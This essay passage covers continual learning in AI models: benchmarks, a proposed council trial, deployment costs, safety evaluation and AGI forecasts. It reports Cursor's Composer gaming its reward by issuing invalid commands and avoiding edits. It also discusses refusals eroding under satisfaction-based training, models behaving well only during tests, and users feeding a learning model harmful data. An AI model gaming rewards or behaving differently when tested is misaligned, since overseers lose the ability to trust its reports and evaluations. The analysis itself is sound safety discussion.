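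Models did worse on that kind of judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models compare 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and checked their choices against the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among people. Researchers develop such preferences over years of seeing projects succeed and fail, so missing experience is a natural explanation. This is easy to test by putting a few dozen judged pairs in the model's context. If its agreement rose to 75%, it had lacked only examples, but if it stayed at 60%, the problem would be in how well the model understands the proposals or in how it learns from examples.

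Models have improved more slowly at computer use, which means operating a computer with mouse and keyboard as an office worker would, than at programming. Amodei said in February that scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15% to between 65 and 70% in 15 months. Several generations of models have come out since, so the figure is a poor guide to scores in December. Still, the rise came without any learning after release. Patel himself attributes the slow progress mostly to problems with training. Shops block automated visitors, so developers have to build imitation websites for practice, and an hour of video fills about a million tokens of context.

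Small errors also add up over long office tasks. If a tax return takes 200 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it will complete the return without a mistake about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it will do so 82% of the time. Both figures assume that the model never notices and corrects a slip. Learning on the job would help if the model kept misreading the same menu, because it could remember the menu next time. It would not help with slips that happen in a different place each time. A single score on a long task doesn't show which kind of error the model is making, but a second attempt at the same task, with notes from the first, would.

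### An experiment at the town hall

Suppose that after six months a model writes worse planning objections than a clerk who started on the same day. That gap has two parts:

gap after six months = gap on day one + (clerk's improvement − model's improvement)

Only the part in brackets is about learning on the job. The table gives invented scores out of 100 for two possible outcomes of the trial.

| | Clerk, day one | Clerk, six months | Model, day one | Model, six months |
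|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model learns too little | 50 | 80 | 55 | 60 |
| Model starts too low | 50 | 80 | 30 | 60 |

The model ends 20 marks behind in both rows. In the upper row it began ahead, but the clerk learned faster, as Patel would expect. In the lower row it began 20 marks behind and learned as much as the clerk did, so better notes or nightly training would be the wrong thing to spend money on. Continual Learning Bench already measures how much a system improves with experience, but it uses short sequences and so far has no human scores for comparison.

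To make the trial fair, the council would have to use the same version of the model throughout and give it transcripts of every meeting and telephone call the clerk took part in. Without the transcripts, the result might show only that the model had less information than the clerk. The markers should not know who wrote each objection.

The council could then find out what kind of learning the model lacked. At the end of the six months, the clerk would write a handbook of everything she had learned, and the council would give it to a new clerk and a fresh copy of the model. If both improve to nearly 80, the knowledge could be put into words and the first copy had just taken poor notes. If only the new clerk improves, the model is bad at using what it reads. If neither improves, the skill probably comes from practice, and premise 2 of the sceptical argument looks much stronger. The council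 could also train another copy every night on the day's work, to see whether changing the weights teaches it what the handbook could not. A failure would be harder to interpret, because it might only mean that current training methods are bad.

Patel could run a smaller version of this test in his own office by comparing a new editor, a model with his past edits in its context, and a model fine-tuned on the same edits. Greenblatt's reply implies that the fine-tuned model would keep up with the editor, while Patel's essay implies that it would still be at five out of ten after six months.

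## How soon deployed models might keep learning

Premise 5 of the sceptical argument is that no method of lasting learning will be ready soon. A method can work in a laboratory long before a company is willing to release it. Even a company that could update a model every night without damaging it would have reasons to keep the released weights fixed.

### Why a company might not use a method that works

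Giving each user personal weights would be expensive. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token. Suppose this takes 20 milliseconds and 50 people are using the model. If they share one set of weights, the chip reads it once and produces a token for each of them. If each person has different weights, the chip has to read 50 sets, which takes a second. In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026), Samuel Knoche expects any method that changes weights user by user to face this problem. He thinks the first uses will be those where many people share an update or a company pays for a model trained on its own code, documents and messages. Low-rank updates would also reduce the cost, since users could still share the main matrices.

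A single set of weights that learned from everyone would be cheaper to run, but it could spread private information. If the town hall's chats helped train it, a resident's confidential complaint about a neighbour might turn up in an answer to a stranger. A dishonest user could also try to teach the model that Harold Pym had won the election. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (June 2026) points out that such users would be hard to catch. A company that sells fine-tuning can check a customer's whole data set before training, but a user chatting with a model that keeps learning could supply harmful material one piece at a time.

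Customers also want software to behave the same way from one day to the next. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, argues that static weights help people trust current models, and that continual learning could make a model behave differently for different users.

### Safety tests on a model that changes

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the current procedure as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The test results stay valid until the next version because users get the same weights the testers had. If the weights kept changing, the results would no longer describe the model in use.

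The change could happen gradually, without an attacker. Suppose a coding model refuses to explain how to break into a server, and the user replies that they are a security professional. Most people who say this may be telling the truth. If training rewards the model whenever the user ends up satisfied, the model will learn to comply more often. A criminal who got the same help would be satisfied too, so training would never penalize the mistake. The model's tendency to refuse could also fade through ordinary forgetting, because it depends on the same weights as everything else the model has learned.

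Some training examples do more of this damage than others. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that examples with large gradients weakened models' safety training most, and that filtering them out preserved it much better. But a sentence that surprises a model, such as one naming a new mayor, tends to produce a large gradient, so this filter might also remove new facts.

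The Oxford group suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version that passed its tests, and retesting it if it drifts further. Whether this works depends heavily on the questions used to measure drift, because if one request in a million is dangerous, a model could start answering every dangerous request with hardly any change in its average behaviour. The model could instead be tested after every update, but if it also learned from the test sessions, it might learn to behave well only during tests.

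External memory already causes a milder form of the problem. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues count memory features among the ways a system's behaviour can change after release, and they object to assessing AI systems as if they were frozen. In a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan makes a similar criticism of alignment methods, many of which assume a single unchanging model. The problem is milder with external memory because a company can find and delete a bad note, while nobody knows how to remove a bad lesson from the weights as reliably.

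As a compromise, a company could let a model keep learning internally and release snapshots after testing them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes this as plausible for the models that change most freely. Continual learning could make models safer, because a company could quickly retrain a model to correct any bad behaviour it noticed.

### Products that learn from their users

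Cursor already releases new weights several times a day. Its Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains it on people's reactions. In a simplified version, the model gets a reward of 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

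0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best if it makes a suggestion only when the chance that the programmer will accept it is above 25%. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each version and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

In March 2026 the company described a similar process for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, each cycle takes about five hours:

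1. Software collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and turns their reactions into rewards.
2. The training program calculates changes to all the weights.
3. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests to check that it has not become noticeably worse.
4. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one.

Speed matters because this kind of training works best on answers from the version being trained. When Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 with real users, the improved version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

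The model also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor originally discarded sessions in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward. A model that learned from conversations about medicine or politics might learn similar exploits that are much harder to detect.

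Cursor's models are the clearest exception to the rule that developers update models only every few months. Even so, each version's weights stay fixed during its few hours of use, and one programmer's remark about one project has almost no influence among billions of tokens. Cursor uses stored context to remember a particular job. Its Projects feature keeps information from months of work and shares it among the project's agents, according to *Cursor lance Projects en version bêta* (2026). Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, which would be closer to what the town hall needs.

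Cursor also still releases named models. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that one of them, Composer 2.5, builds on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Learning from users therefore seems to supplement ordinary development at Cursor.

### Five forecasts

People who forecast when models will keep learning often have different achievements in mind.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What is to happen | When |
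|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | 50% by 2032 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | June 2025 | The same | 50% by the end of 2028 |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI | In about ten years |
| Adam Khoja | October 2025 | A company releases a model with an AGI score above 95% | 50% by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2030 |
| Sholto Douglas | December 2025 | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" | 2026 |

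In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel gave the example of an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. He saw no obvious way to add such learning to language models, but he thought seven years was a long time in AI, since GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier.

If the chance of success were the same every year, even odds by the end of 2032 would mean about a 28% chance by the end of 2028. Patel probably gives more weight to the early years. He expects the yearly probability of AGI to fall sharply after 2030, because developers cannot keep quadrupling the computing power used in training every year.

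Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied beneath the essay that this was his only serious disagreement with Patel. He expects AI to become better than people at programming and then to speed up AI research, so that a discovery that seems due in 2032 arrives several years earlier. Ryan Greenblatt also thinks AI will probably take over AI research before it can learn on the job as efficiently as the best people. If they are right, models that cannot learn as people do might still invent the method that lets later models do so.

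Khoja's two figures imply a 60% chance that a model will pass 95% on the AGI score in 2029 or 2030 if none has by the end of 2028. Khoja and Hiscott think memory storage needs a "standard breakthrough", comparable to the first reasoning models in 2024, but probably not one as fundamental as the transformer. They expect ordinary engineering to close the other gaps.

Khoja and Patel could both be right. A model might remember last week's conversations well enough to score above 95% in 2028 and still be a mediocre video editor after six months on the job.

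### The record up to December 2026

Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the only forecast that is nearly due. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seemed. Transformer reported that the two statements made some people wonder whether Anthropic knew something that other researchers did not.

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, Douglas's forecast looks wrong if he meant that released models would store what they learned in their weights. Anthropic still promises customers that it will not update the weights of a released model. Google's sleep framework let one model retain two languages, which is far less than it would have to retain from a year of office work. In the November experiment, a model with 27 billion weights edited itself, but every session started again from the original weights, so the improvements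 did not accumulate (The Rio Times, *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, 2026). Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves.

The forecast looks better if using notes and context counts as learning. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the games in ARC-AGI-3 when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning. A year before, no model had come close to learning unfamiliar games that well. But on Continual Learning Bench, which is closer to office work, the best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. The newest models have no published results on that benchmark.

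*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a post from early 2026, made a more modest prediction: better use of notes and long contexts would make this kind of learning "quite useful over 2026 and 2027", with no new invention. That fits the record well so far. ChatGPT's memory has improved, and Claude Fable 5 does better at Slay the Spire when it can use files.

Companies may also have unreleased methods. If Anthropic or OpenAI had an internal model that keeps learning, this evidence would not include it until the company sold a snapshot, and perhaps not even then. Patel expected some warning, because companies are keen to release new things and would probably put out a flawed early version first. Cursor's five-hour cycle arguably fits that description, although it covers only programming.

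### Are the methods waiting for someone to scale them up?

Knoche's title refers to the possibility that the necessary ideas already exist and that a large company could get a sudden improvement by applying them to a large model. He considers Titans and Hope especially promising. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and trained on 30 billion tokens. For Hope, researchers trained a 1.3-billion-weight model on 100 billion tokens and adapted an 8-billion-weight Llama model using another 15 billion tokens. A leading model trains on tens of trillions of tokens or more, so nobody outside the companies knows how these designs would perform at that scale. Knoche also notes that Google's Jeff Dean has mentioned Titans as a possible part of future Gemini models.

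Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning, the work behind Hope, was "not a breakthrough" and probably just made models forget a little less. Liu thinks a system that learned as people do would have to collect its own training data and work out what problem it was trying to solve, while current methods rely on people to prepare the data. Nested Learning's lead author, Ali Behrouz, also doubted that his results were enough.

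A commenter beneath Knoche's post suggests that models mainly lack suitable training data. They learn to handle long texts by training on books and PDFs, which rarely show someone failing at a task, getting feedback and improving. On this view, Titans might already be capable of crude continual learning if trained on the right examples. Companies with many users are well placed to collect such examples, as Cursor does when a programmer rejects an edit. The argument is plausible but untested, and only an expensive training run could test it.

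Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed are more confident that forgetting can be overcome, but they don't think today's language models are the right starting point. In their interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton says the term "continual learning" would once have made no sense, because people assumed all learning was continual. Their company, Oak Lab, wants to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. A single H100 chip can draw 700 watts.

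Oak Lab's target has no date. According to Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, Sutton thinks continual backpropagation at least proves that loss of plasticity can be solved, though that is a separate problem from forgetting.

### From a missing ability to a date

Suppose premise 4 is true and general intelligence requires lasting learning along with several other abilities. It then arrives when the last of them does:

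date of AGI = the latest of the dates on which each ability arrives

So the chance of AGI by a given year can be no higher than the chance of lasting learning by that year. Someone who gives lasting learning a 20% chance by 2028 should give AGI at most 20%. The sceptical argument is right about this limit, but the limit depends on the estimate for lasting learning, which can't be derived from the fact that models lack the ability today. Patel's estimate for 2032 puts the limit at 50%, which is too high to justify dismissing AGI within seven years.

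Even if someone solved lasting learning next month, AGI might still be far away because models could remain unreliable at something else.

One way to estimate how soon deployed models might keep learning is to look at how quickly earlier gaps closed. GPT-4 scored zero on four of the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. Two and a half years later, GPT-5 scored zero only on memory storage. For vision, Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-4o scored 43.8% on part of SPACE, a spatial reasoning test, in May 2024, and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025. The human average is 88.9%, so models closed 60% of the gap in 15 months. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score in the standard setup rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in nine months.

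These examples are encouraging, but memory storage is the one ability still at zero, perhaps because it is the hardest. Researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting since 1989 and still have not eliminated it. Some other gaps are not closing quickly either. When Khoja and Hiscott wrote, the best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether a video was physically possible.

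Henning (2025) concludes in *Continual Learning* that any confident date for AGI is an illusion. Forecasters can extend a curve of rising scores for language or vision, but they have no such curve for continual learning, where scores have stayed at zero.

The zero is partly due to the scoring. *A Definition of AGI* gives no credit for notes, and its test is too coarse to detect laboratory progress such as sparse memory fine-tuning. But such results come from different models and tests, so they don't form a trend that could be used to predict when deployed models will keep learning. Similarly, GPT-4's zero for on-the-spot reasoning would not have helped a forecaster in 2023 predict the reasoning models that appeared the following year.

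Henning's argument is a good reason to distrust precise dates, including Khoja's. But it does not support premise 5's claim that lasting learning won't arrive soon, because if nobody can predict when it will arrive, we can't rule out that it will by 2028. Premise 5 is reasonable as a guess about the next few months, but as a firm claim about the next several years it goes beyond the evidence. Even Patel, who has done the most to popularize the argument, thinks a solution by 2032 is as likely as not.

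Surveys of experts would not easily settle how soon deployed models might keep learning, because the answer depends on whom researchers ask. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that most of the people it interviewed for a report on the barriers to AGI believe that scaling up language models will be enough to reach it. It also warns that businesses might take considerable time to adopt AI that could do most intellectual work. A model may therefore be able to learn a clerk's job well before town halls use it.

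### If every copy learned what one copy learned

Patel expects human-like learning to take years to arrive, but he also expects a "huge discontinuity" in the value of AI when it does. A clerk who learns to write better planning objections improves one office, but if a model's copies could combine what they learned, each would benefit from all the others' work. If a clerk sees 200 planning decisions a year, copies of one model in 1,000 town halls would together see 200,000, as many as the clerk would see in 1,000 years. With copies in every kind of office, Patel writes, one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world at once, and it might become a superintelligence without any further improvement in its algorithms.

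How much the copies gained would depend on what they had to learn. A better way to explain flood risk would help in every town, but knowing the habits of Dunmarsh's planning committee would be useless in Saltby. The developer would also have to merge a thousand sets of lessons without erasing any of them, and town halls might refuse to share confidential cases. Greenblatt adds that progress might be slower if learning efficiently from each experience takes a lot of computing power.

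The methods may also arrive in stages. Kokotajlo describes a company fine-tuning its model every week and then every day, with more and more data from real work, until something more elegant replaces this in 2027. Cursor was already updating a model several times a day in March 2026, and it measured improvements of a few per cent.

Knoche compares continual learning to the arrival of reasoning models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a person. This length had doubled about every seven months over six years, but from 2024 it doubled every four or five months, which many people attribute to reinforcement learning. That raised growth from about 3.3-fold a year to about 6.3-fold. If continual learning had a similar effect, progress would become much faster, but without the overnight jump that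 Patel's argument suggests.

Shared learning would spread mistakes as quickly as skills. If the Dunmarsh copy wrongly concluded that councils ignore objections about traffic, the copies in a thousand town halls could stop mentioning traffic the next morning.
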